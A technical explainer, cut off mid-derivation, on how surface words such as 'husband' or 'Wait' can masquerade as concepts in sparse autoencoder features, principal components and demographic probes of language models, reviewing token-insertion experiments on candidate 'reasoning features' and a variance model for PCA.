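# Surface-word artefacts in principal components and demographic probes of language models

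## What features, probes and principal components measure

Interpretability researchers often want to know whether a language model represents some concept, such as the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the gender of the user. The model's internal states are just numbers, and sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and linear probes are widely used to interpret them. Each of these methods can respond to a particular word that tends to accompany a concept, and researchers can mistake this for a response to the concept itself.

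### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer, with $d$ in the thousands for models of ordinary size. A token's activation can depend on the tokens before it, so the last token's activation may carry information about the whole text. Researchers who want one vector per text usually use the last token's activation or the average of all the tokens' activations.

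An activation is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. Its dot product with a vector of length one is its projection, which measures how far the point lies along that vector's direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts as such directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as $h=\sum_i c_i$, where the activation $h$ is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the difference to "king" gives a point near "queen", which suggests that the difference is a gender direction.

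Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but finding a linear direction for one concept is no reason to expect one for the next. For example, the GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one set of analogy tests but less than 30% on a larger one. Researchers also use "gender" to mean different things. One group studied the step from "king" to "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only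 for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. The dataset matters especially for surface-word artefacts because it determines which words happen to accompany the concept.

### What goes in and what comes out

A feature is a direction or unit in activation space whose value researchers read as the presence of some property of the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels. It is a small network that takes in an activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it:

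$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $a$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is the value of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in activation space, as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) sets out. In the basic design that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, training minimises

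$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises large total feature values, which pushes most feature values to zero. The SAEs in one family for Llama 3.1 8B each have 32,000 or 128,000 features, 8 or 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't refer to concepts. Features are named after training, and because there are tens of thousands of them, the naming is typically done by another language model, which reads the passages where a feature takes its highest values and describes what they seem to share. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these descriptions by training SAEs on networks with random weights. In many settings, and more so with larger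 networks, the descriptions scored about as well as those for a trained model. The features from random networks tended to respond to only one token or a handful of tokens. A feature can therefore get a high-scoring description by tracking a token, even in a network that has learned nothing.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also works without labels, but its criterion is variance. It takes in a set of activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, often one per text, subtracts their mean $\bar{x}$ and forms the covariance matrix

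$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}$$

The first principal component is the direction $v_1$ along which the centred activations vary most. It is the leading eigenvector of $C$:

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}v^{\top}Cv,\qquad Cv_1=\lambda_1v_1$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the variance along $v_1$, and $\lambda_1$ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues is the share of the total variance that the component accounts for. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. Each text gets a score on the first component, $v_1^{\top}(x-\bar{x})$. The researcher has to work out what, if anything, a high score means. The sign of the score is arbitrary, because $-v_1$ satisfies the same equations.

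A probe needs labels. It is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations, and in the linear case with two classes it computes

$$s=w^{\top}x+b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the probability $p$ is high for texts with the label and low for the rest. The trained probe gives a prediction for each text, and its accuracy is measured on texts it has not seen. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, warn, as others have, that a probe can score well by memorising which word goes with which label. To remove what memorising alone can achieve, they subtract the probe's score on a control task, in which each word type has a random label, from its real score. This correction suits labels that belong to single words, such as part of speech, better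 than labels that belong to the author of a whole text.

A probe finds a direction that predicts a label, while a principal component finds one that accounts for variance, so the two methods can pick out different directions in the same activations. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built a simulation in which every input depended on two hidden quantities. A linear readout recovered both almost perfectly from a wide network with random weights, and equally well from a network trained with a penalty on large weights. The first two principal components accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the trained network and aligned with the two quantities, but in the random network they accounted for about 25% and did not align with them. The paper's other experiments concern vision models, but the same algebra applies to text. A probe can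 succeed on a direction that carries too little variance to show up in PCA, and the leading component can follow a feature that the researchers were not looking for.

### A word that accompanies the writer's gender

A surface cue is a word, spelling or stylistic mark that accompanies a concept in the data without being the concept. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses this distinction to sort SAE features. A rater reads ten passages on which the feature is strong and asks whether one rule about form, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase or a piece of markup, explains at least eight of them. The feature counts as conceptual only if a shared meaning is the best explanation for at least six and no rule about form is enough by itself.

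An invented example shows how a surface cue can affect features, probes and principal components. Of twenty short texts about weddings, ten are by women and ten are by men. The word "husband" occurs in eight of the women's texts and one of the men's. The example assumes that the model encodes nothing about the writer, and that "husband" adds a fixed vector of length 3 to the activation that represents the text.

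An SAE with a feature for the token "husband" will show that feature in 80% of the women's texts and 10% of the men's. A researcher who ranks features by the difference between the two groups will find it near the top, and "female writer" is a tempting name for it. (Inserting the token into unrelated text, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, is one way to catch the mistake.)

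PCA ranks directions by the variance along them. "Husband" occurs in 45% of the texts, so it creates a variance of $3^2\times0.45\times0.55\approx2.2$ along its vector. If nothing else in the activations varies as much and the other differences are unrelated to the word, the first principal component points along that vector. The women's texts then average about $+1.05$ on this component and the men's about $-1.05$. On a plot it looks like a gender axis, although by construction the activations contain no gender direction.

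A probe trained to predict the writer's gender can learn to answer "woman" whenever the vector for "husband" is present. If eight of ten women and one of ten men mention a husband, the probe classifies eight women and nine men correctly, an accuracy of 85%. On twenty texts about gardening by the same people, none of which mentions a husband, it will classify everyone as a man and score 50%.

All three computations in this example are correct, but the researcher gives the result the wrong name. A toy case can show only that this mistake is possible. We would have to measure how much the words "husband" and "wife" shift an actual probe's output.

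### Three claims about an attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or religion, on which anti-discrimination law commonly forbids employers, lenders and others to base decisions. Legal lists vary and often omit social class and education, but researchers tend to study these traits alongside protected attributes. A demographic probe is a probe whose label is a protected attribute or a related trait. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used synthetic conversations to train linear probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes one probe per layer for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The inputs were short user introductions followed by an unfinished sentence about the user's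 attribute, and the probes had an extra class for "no information".

Suppose a user writes "My husband cried during the vows." A researcher might claim that the word "husband" is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover from the activations whether it occurred. This could be true even if the model represents nothing about the writer.

A stronger claim is that the attribute is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict the writer's gender from texts that reveal it in different ways. A good score on one dataset does not establish this, as the 85% in the wedding example shows. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites the data-processing inequality, by which an activation cannot carry more information about a label than the text it was computed from. If "husband" is the only clue in the text, an activation that stores the word and one that stores "female" will predict the label equally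 well. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether the model has inferred the attribute from the word or the probe only detects the word itself.

Testing a probe on texts with different wording is more informative than testing it on texts with similar wording. Garg reanalysed published probes that test whether a statement is true. On statements that compare numbers, a classifier that saw only the words and characters scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on those statements was little evidence that the probe detected truth. When Garg trained the same kind of text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, about chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, so they used information in the activations that the wording could not supply.

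The third claim is that the model uses the attribute, so that its output would differ if the stored attribute did. A probe can decode an attribute that the model does not use. Wang and colleagues point to a method by Elazar and colleagues that tests for use directly, by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how the model's performance changes. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a wide gap between what a probe could read and what the model used when Mistral-7B answered opinion surveys on behalf of demographic groups. A linear probe on a single attention head (one small component of a layer) came 21–31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own answers did. Yet swapping the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. One task on one small model is too little evidence to conclude that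 models generally do not use the information they store about people.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports that markers of race, gender and age in users' writing consistently influenced answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. This result alone does not establish whether the model first inferred an identity or responded directly to the wording. The inference is easier to see when the task requires it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a test in which a user mentions liking the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style infobox about that user. A model that writes "Male" has inferred an attribute from a surface cue and used it in its answer, whether or not the guess is right.

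### Another meaning of "demographic probing"

Some papers use "demographic probing" to mean putting a demographic cue into a prompt and comparing the answers, without using a classifier or examining activations. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. Its cues include a first name such as Tyrone, a rewording in African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation and an explicit statement of race and gender. Changes in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same type of cue, but only at about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group, so the type of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. These results are evidence about how cues affect output, which is relevant to whether a model uses demographic information, but they don't show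 what a classifier would find in the activations.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses both methods to infer users' traits from their conversations. It prompts the model Kimi to guess the traits and trains linear probes on the activations of Gemma and Llama models to predict them. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency, while the probes beat that baseline in some of the later layers. Because the two methods were applied to different models, the results do not show that a model's activations contain more information about users than its answers do.

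## Features that respond to tokens instead of the concept

A feature's name may be wrong if the texts used to identify it share a few words as well as a concept. "Reasoning features" are a good example. Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and several research groups have looked for SAE features that mark such text. Chains of thought also reuse certain words, such as "Wait", "But" and "Let", so Ma and colleagues tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or to these words.

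Under one definition, a feature is a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. Its value must be reliably higher on text that involves reasoning than on other text. It must not become active on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. And its value must stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning.

### Selecting candidates and inserting tokens

Ma and colleagues began with the usual selection method, which compares each feature's values on two sets of text. The reasoning texts came from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and from General Inquiry, a set of 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects. The non-reasoning texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. A feature has a value at every token, so its score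 on a text was the highest of these values. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$:

$$d_i=\frac{m_i-m_i'}{s_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the feature's mean score on reasoning text, $m_i'$ is its mean score on non-reasoning text, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. A $d$ of 0.8 means the two means are 0.8 standard deviations apart. If the scores were normally distributed, a random reasoning text would outscore a random non-reasoning text 71% of the time. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their mean $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, depending on the model, the layer and the set of reasoning texts.

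This selection cannot isolate reasoning, because worked mathematics also differs from web text in subject, format and tone. The candidates depended heavily on the choice of reasoning texts. In six layers of the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates were the same for s1K and General Inquiry. A feature that tracked reasoning in general would probably rank high on both.

The next step was to find the tokens that most strongly activate each candidate. For every token $t$ that occurred often enough in the reasoning texts, Ma and colleagues averaged the feature's value over all the positions $\mathcal{I}_t$ where the token occurred:

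$$\bar f_{i,t}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_t|}\sum_{(x,j)\in\mathcal{I}_t} f_i(x,j)$$

Here $f_i(x,j)$ is the value of feature $i$ at position $j$ of text $x$. They ranked bigrams (two adjacent tokens) and trigrams (three adjacent tokens) in the same way. They then inserted high-ranking tokens into 500 Pile texts and compared the feature's scores on these texts with its scores on 500 unaltered ones. They used eight insertion methods. Four inserted three single tokens at the start of the text, at scattered positions, in place of random words, or into a list. The other four inserted two bigrams, one trigram, or tokens together with the words that often precede them.

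A second Cohen's $d$ measured how far the insertion raised the feature's scores, and the most effective of the eight methods determined the feature's class:

- token-driven: $d\ge 0.8$ with $p<0.01$
- partially token-driven: $0.5\le d<0.8$ with $p<0.01$
- weakly token-driven: $0.2\le d<0.5$ with $p<0.05$
- context-dependent: $d<0.2$ or $p\ge 0.05$

Taking the largest of eight effects biases the result slightly upwards. With 500 texts in each group, the sampling error of $d$ is only about 0.06, so chance would rarely lift an unresponsive feature above the lowest threshold, 0.2. That threshold is still lenient, because at $d=0.2$, again assuming normal distributions, a text with inserted tokens outscores an unaltered text only 56% of the time. Because the comparison is with unaltered text, a feature that responds to any disruption would also count as token-driven. Inserting random tokens as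 a control would have identified such features.

### How many features the tokens activated

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a weak effect in the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning texts. The abstract by Ma and colleagues gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight widen it slightly, to between 43% and 96%. Six of these eight used other models, and two used other ways of ranking the features. The table shows the percentage of candidates in each class for six of the 22 configurations.

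| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | s1K | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | s1K | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | General Inquiry | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |
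| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The headline range combines effects of very different strengths. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 44% showed a large effect and 26% showed no meaningful effect. In the two Gemma-2 models, only 1% to 8% of candidates showed large effects, and most features that responded did so weakly. The claim that a few tokens strongly activate many "reasoning features" therefore has good support for Gemma-3 and the two Llama-based models, but little for Gemma-2.

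Even in Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with s1K, where the fewest main candidates responded, inserting tokens visibly increased the activations. The mean score rose from 416.5 on unaltered text to 549.8 after the best insertion, which closed 94% of the gap to real reasoning text, at 558.3. However, a minority of very high scores dominates the mean. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on real reasoning text, which closed only 36% of the gap.

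For the same layer of Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues report that putting three single tokens at the start of the text was the best insertion method for 69.7% of the features. Inserting bigrams came second, but they do not report how many features bigrams activated. This ranking suggests that most features did not need a particular phrase, but it does not rule out that some needed a pair of tokens. Ma and colleagues inserted the three tokens together, so the result would be the same whether a feature needed one of them or two.

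Researchers had studied responses to word combinations before SAEs became common. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security", which mean something that neither word means alone. Token pairs that recur can also affect principal components by adding variance to a set of activations, even if no one has identified a feature for them.

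A feature can respond to hundreds of different tokens, any few of which are enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues calculated the share of each feature's total activation that came from its 30 strongest tokens. The average share was lowest, at 0.40, for the s1K candidates in layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, yet 90% of those candidates responded to inserted tokens.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that did not respond to inserted tokens might still have tracked reasoning, so Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of them per configuration using Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model. Gemini received a feature's strongest tokens and some passages on which the feature's value was high, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote non-reasoning texts that fitted the pattern and paraphrases of reasoning passages. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if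 the feature's value exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the value fell below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the definition of a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Testing another 126 features from the additional configurations gave the same result.

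One feature in Gemma-3-4B had high values on a passage about how to share 17 candies between two children. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects first-person planning, such as "I" followed by "need" or "should". It was also active on a text about someone assembling a bookshelf, but nearly inactive on a paraphrase of the candy passage that kept the division and removed the first person. Another feature responded to words like "separately" and "individually", whether the text was about multiplying numbers or packing china.

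The paraphrases are the stronger evidence, because they show that a feature's value can collapse while the calculation stays the same. Some of the false positives are less convincing. In one, a person works out which button changes the hour on an alarm clock, which arguably takes a little reasoning. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict, and the test had no positive control (a feature known to track reasoning), so it's unclear how often a genuine feature would pass.

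Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three s1K candidates in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of the features and did not change for the third. The fall to 13.6% is large, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Adding such a strong signal to the activations may simply disrupt the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the features represent.

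### Why a sparsity penalty can favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent a cue more readily than the concept it accompanies. Let $v_1,\dots,v_k$ be directions of length one at right angles to each other. The activation for a piece of reasoning is

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

The first term represents a cue, such as the token "wait", which always adds the same amount $a$ along the direction $v_1$. The second term represents the rest of the reasoning, which varies between passages. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over the other $k-1$ directions, with an average squared length of one. If $a=b$, the two terms are equally strong overall.

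The theorem assumes that the SAE already has the ideal dictionary, meaning that the columns of its matrix $W$ are exactly $v_1,\dots,v_k$. It chooses the feature values $z$ that minimise

$$\lVert h-Wz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Without the penalty, these features would reconstruct $h$ perfectly. With it, the problem splits into a separate problem for each direction, because the directions are at right angles. Writing $x_i$ for the length of $h$ along $v_i$, the solution is

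$$z_i^\star=\operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i|-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

Every value shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any value that was smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it keeps $a-\lambda/2$ if $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The rest of the reasoning has a typical value of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction. As the number of directions grows, these values shrink until nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem bounds the total that survives:

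$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k}(z_i^\star)^2\right]\le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The quantity $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical value in one direction. With $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, for example, the cue keeps a value of 0.9, or 81% of its squared length, however large $k$ is. By the exact formula in the proof, the rest of the reasoning keeps an expected 42% of its squared length if it spreads over 25 directions, and about 1% if it spreads over 400.

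A similar result covers SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest feature values and set the rest to zero. Such an SAE keeps the cue as long as it is among the $K$ largest values. The expected share of the spread-out part that it recovers is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1))+2\bigr)$$

This share shrinks towards zero if $K$ stays fixed while $k$ grows.

These proofs concern how a given dictionary encodes an activation and do not show that training produces such a dictionary. A real SAE has to learn its directions, usually has many more of them than the activation has dimensions, and computes its feature values with a simple encoder that may not find the best solution. The Gemma-3 SAEs in the experiments also used a different penalty, $\ell_0$ regularisation, which penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their values. This penalty also removes small values when the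 directions are at right angles, but neither theorem covers it.

A more important assumption is that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue. If all reasoning passages shared a second direction unrelated to wording, the same argument would show that the SAE keeps it. The theorem thus explains what happens to a concept spread over many dimensions, but it does not show whether reasoning is such a concept. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a complete account of how SAEs train.

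### Whether a feature can track both the cue and the concept

A token-driven feature may still be related to the concept. Ma and colleagues point out that words and reasoning are not opposites, because a chain of thought consists of words. A model that has just written "Wait" may go on to check its last step. A feature active at this token might represent the word, or it might reflect a state that the word causes in the model. Inserting "Wait" into a web page would activate the feature in both cases, so token injection shows that a token is enough to activate a feature, but not what the feature represents.

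The same ambiguity arises when "husband" activates a feature named after the writer's gender. Texts that contain the cue without the concept, or the concept without the cue, can help to resolve it. The paraphrased reasoning passages are one such test, and they count against the idea that the feature reflects a general state of reasoning, since it should then have stayed active when the reasoning was reworded.

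Another objection is that the definition of a genuine feature is too strict. Ma and colleagues made it strict because they wanted to test claims that a single feature represents reasoning. A feature that responds to typical phrases could still be a useful detector on ordinary text, where the phrases and the reasoning usually occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a feature can be useful in a classifier without showing what the original model computes. However, the reasoning candidates were not especially good detectors. When the team ranked the features of Gemma-3-4B at layer 22 by how well they separated the two kinds of text, the top 100 gave a reasoning text the higher score only 67% of the time on average.

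A concept may also be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. Ma and colleagues say that their results do not rule this out, and their theorem makes it plausible. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge features by how well they jointly cover the meanings in the data, instead of expecting each one to stand for a single concept. On this view, a set of features could represent reasoning even if no single feature passed the insertion and paraphrase tests. But a set can also respond to particular words, so anyone claiming that it represents reasoning would have to repeat those tests on the whole set.

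The choice of SAE matters too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that features tied to one token were 46 times as common in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The order was reversed among the candidate reasoning features of Ma and colleagues, where inserted tokens activated 67% to 83% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 43% to 46% of those from Gemma-2-9B. The two studies measure different things and compare SAE families across different language models. Still, the contrast suggests that the number of single-token features in an SAE is a poor guide to how token-sensitive its "concept" features are.

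Training SAEs differently might reduce the problem. *Beyond Token Scale* proposes SAEs that work on spans of text instead of individual tokens, and trains them on pairs of non-overlapping spans from the same document to favour what the spans have in common over the exact wording of either. But two spans from the same document often share vocabulary as well as meaning, so the features could still respond to shared words.

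### How long word identity persists through the layers

A feature or probe in a late layer can respond to a word only if the activations there still carry information about that word. The evidence only partly supports the idea that a model replaces words with meanings as text passes through its layers, which would make word artefacts a problem mainly in the early layers.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained separate probes on 25 models and six languages to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the base form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers and did worse in later ones, although accuracy fell less in large text-generating models. In Turkish, base-form accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian and Chinese it stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 in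 later layers. Inflection accuracy stayed at around 0.9 or above across layers in every language but Turkish. Part of the difference may arise because base forms are harder to predict, since there are far more of them than inflections and rare words caused most of the errors.

Li and Subramani also ran a control task with random labels. For the base forms, the real labels were hardly easier to learn than the random ones. They conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. For demographic probes, this means a probe can tell words apart from their early activations well enough to learn almost any label for them.

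Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to try to recover each input token from its activation. They tested models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and two models built to measure similarity of meaning. The probes performed best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Performance then rose partway back before declining again near the end.

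Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether shared words distort the distances between sentences. Each test used an original sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shared many words with the original but meant something else. A layer passed if the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Errors caused by shared words were most frequent in the middle layers, where the probes had most trouble recovering the tokens, and became less common in later layers but did not disappear. Words can therefore still shape the geometry of activations when a linear probe cannot easily recover them.

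In the Llama and Gemma models, a summary vector that averaged the activations of all tokens generally gave fewer errors than one taken from the last token, especially on sentences that differed only in the name of a person, place or thing. The two models trained to compare meanings made almost no mistakes on those sentences, but still had trouble when the distractor changed an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects.

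Ma and colleagues studied middle and late layers because features there depended less on individual tokens than features in early or final layers, but inserted tokens still activated many of their candidate features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that features tied to one token persist more strongly across layers than features with several meanings. Moving a probe to a later layer may weaken the influence of individual words, but the probe still needs to be tested on different wording.

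### Separating token information from word meaning

A word's spelling and its meaning may lie in partly separate directions of the same activation. Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested this in Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025). Feucht and colleagues had earlier found that some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy text token by token, while others copy the meaning of whole words. Feucht, Wallace and Bau built two matrices from the weights of these heads. Multiplying an activation by the "token lens" extracts information about how a word is written, and multiplying it by the "concept lens" extracts information about what the word means.

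They then tried the kind of arithmetic that takes "king" to "queen". On pairs of countries and capital cities, raw activations gave the right answer about 50% of the time. With the concept lens applied, accuracy was comparable to the model's own when given five worked examples in its prompt. The token lens worked better on changes of form, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", where it raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%. But plural nouns worked with either lens, perhaps because a plural changes both the spelling and the meaning.

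Family words that differ in gender, such as "husband" and "wife", also worked better with the concept lens than with raw activations or the token lens. This shows that the model stores more about these words than their spelling, but it doesn't solve the problem for demographic probes. The concept lens would preserve the meaning of "husband" as a married man, which a probe could use to predict that the writer is a woman, even if the model had inferred nothing about the writer.

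## How a token pair can dominate a principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance, so a few words can determine the first component of a set of texts collected to study a concept, as "husband" did in the wedding example. A simple mathematical model shows when a pair of tokens would do this. In measurements of real language models, components often follow something other than the concept of interest, but the known cases involve outlying activations, word length and words that occur together, not an isolated token pair.

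### Variance from a concept and from a token pair

Suppose that each text has one activation,

$$h=a\,c\,u+b\,t\,v+\varepsilon$$

The variable $c$ is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is defined the same way for a particular token pair. The directions $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The concept shifts the activation by a distance $a$, and the pair shifts it by a distance $b$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and is unrelated to $c$ and $t$. The model and its numbers are invented, so the results in this part and the next two are derived rather than measured.

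If a share $q$ of the texts contain the concept, $c$ has variance $q(1-q)$, and if a share $p$ contain the pair, $t$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The variances along the two directions are

$$\operatorname{Var}(u^\top h)=a^2q(1-q)+\sigma^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(v^\top h)=b^2p(1-p)+\sigma^2$$

If $c$ and $t$ are independent, the covariance between the two directions is zero, so $u$ and $v$ are themselves principal components. The noise adds the same amount to both variances. The pair's direction is therefore the first component whenever

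$$b^2p(1-p)>a^2q(1-q)$$

Whether this inequality holds does not depend on what the directions mean. A concept that occurs in half the texts and shifts the activation by $a=2$ has a variance of $4\times0.25=1.00$. A token pair that occurs in only 5% of the texts but shifts the activation by $b=5$ has a variance of $25\times0.0475\approx1.19$, so the pair determines the first component and the concept appears only on the second. Without noise, a plot of the first component shows 95% of the texts at one point and the rest five units away.

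A rarer pair must shift the activation more to exceed the same concept. The shift must be greater than 2.5 for a pair in 20% of the texts, 4.6 for a pair in 5%, and 10 for a pair in 1%. Single directions tied to a few tokens are plausible, since Ma and colleagues found that 30% to 78% of their candidate "reasoning features", depending on the configuration, had over half of their total activation on 30 tokens. But these percentages don't measure how large $b$ is compared with the shift that a concept causes.

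A single text can also change which direction comes first. In a sample of 100 texts, half of them with the concept, the pair with $b=5$ has a variance of 1.19 if it occurs in five texts and 0.96 if it occurs in four.

### A pair that occurs only with the concept

A surface cue accompanies the concept, so $c$ and $t$ are correlated. The covariance matrix in the directions $u$ and $v$ is then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}a^2q(1-q)&ab\,\kappa\\ab\,\kappa&b^2p(1-p)\end{pmatrix}+\sigma^2 I,\qquad \kappa=P(c=1,\,t=1)-pq$$

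Let $a=2$ and $b=4$. The concept occurs in half the texts, and the pair occurs in 20% of those texts and nowhere else. Then $q=0.5$, $p=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.1-0.05=0.05$, which gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4\\0.4&1.44\end{pmatrix}+\sigma^2 I$$

Without the noise, the larger eigenvalue is $1.22+\sqrt{0.22^2+0.4^2}\approx1.68$, and the first component is about $0.51u+0.86v$, which is closer to the pair's direction than to the other. The table shows the texts' positions before noise is added and the data are centred.

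| Texts | Share of all texts | Shift | Score on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | 50% | none | 0 |
| With the concept, without the pair | 40% | $2u$ | 1.02 |
| With the concept and the pair | 10% | $2u+4v$ | 4.46 |

The concept is equally strong in both groups that have it, but a researcher who plots these scores will see three groups and may conclude that the concept comes in degrees, with a "strong" form in the last group. Reading the highest-scoring texts will not correct the mistake, because they all contain the concept.

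The texts with the concept have an average score of 1.71, and those without it average 0. The concept contributes 1.02 of this gap, and the token pair contributes 0.69, or about 40%. Without noise, the score correlates at 0.66 with the concept and 0.93 with the pair.

If the researcher removes the texts containing the pair and reruns PCA, the first component becomes $u$ and the "strong" group disappears. This check is easy once someone suspects the right words, but a real dataset contains thousands of possible pairs.

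### Two words that add variance together

The model above gives the pair a direction of its own, as if the language model had a feature that detects the combination. A pair can also dominate a component without any such feature. Suppose that each of two words adds a vector of length $b$ in its own direction, $v_1$ or $v_2$, and that these directions are at right angles. Each word occurs in a share $p$ of the texts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their occurrences. The variance along the direction midway between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is

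$$(1+\rho)\,b^2p(1-p)+\sigma^2$$

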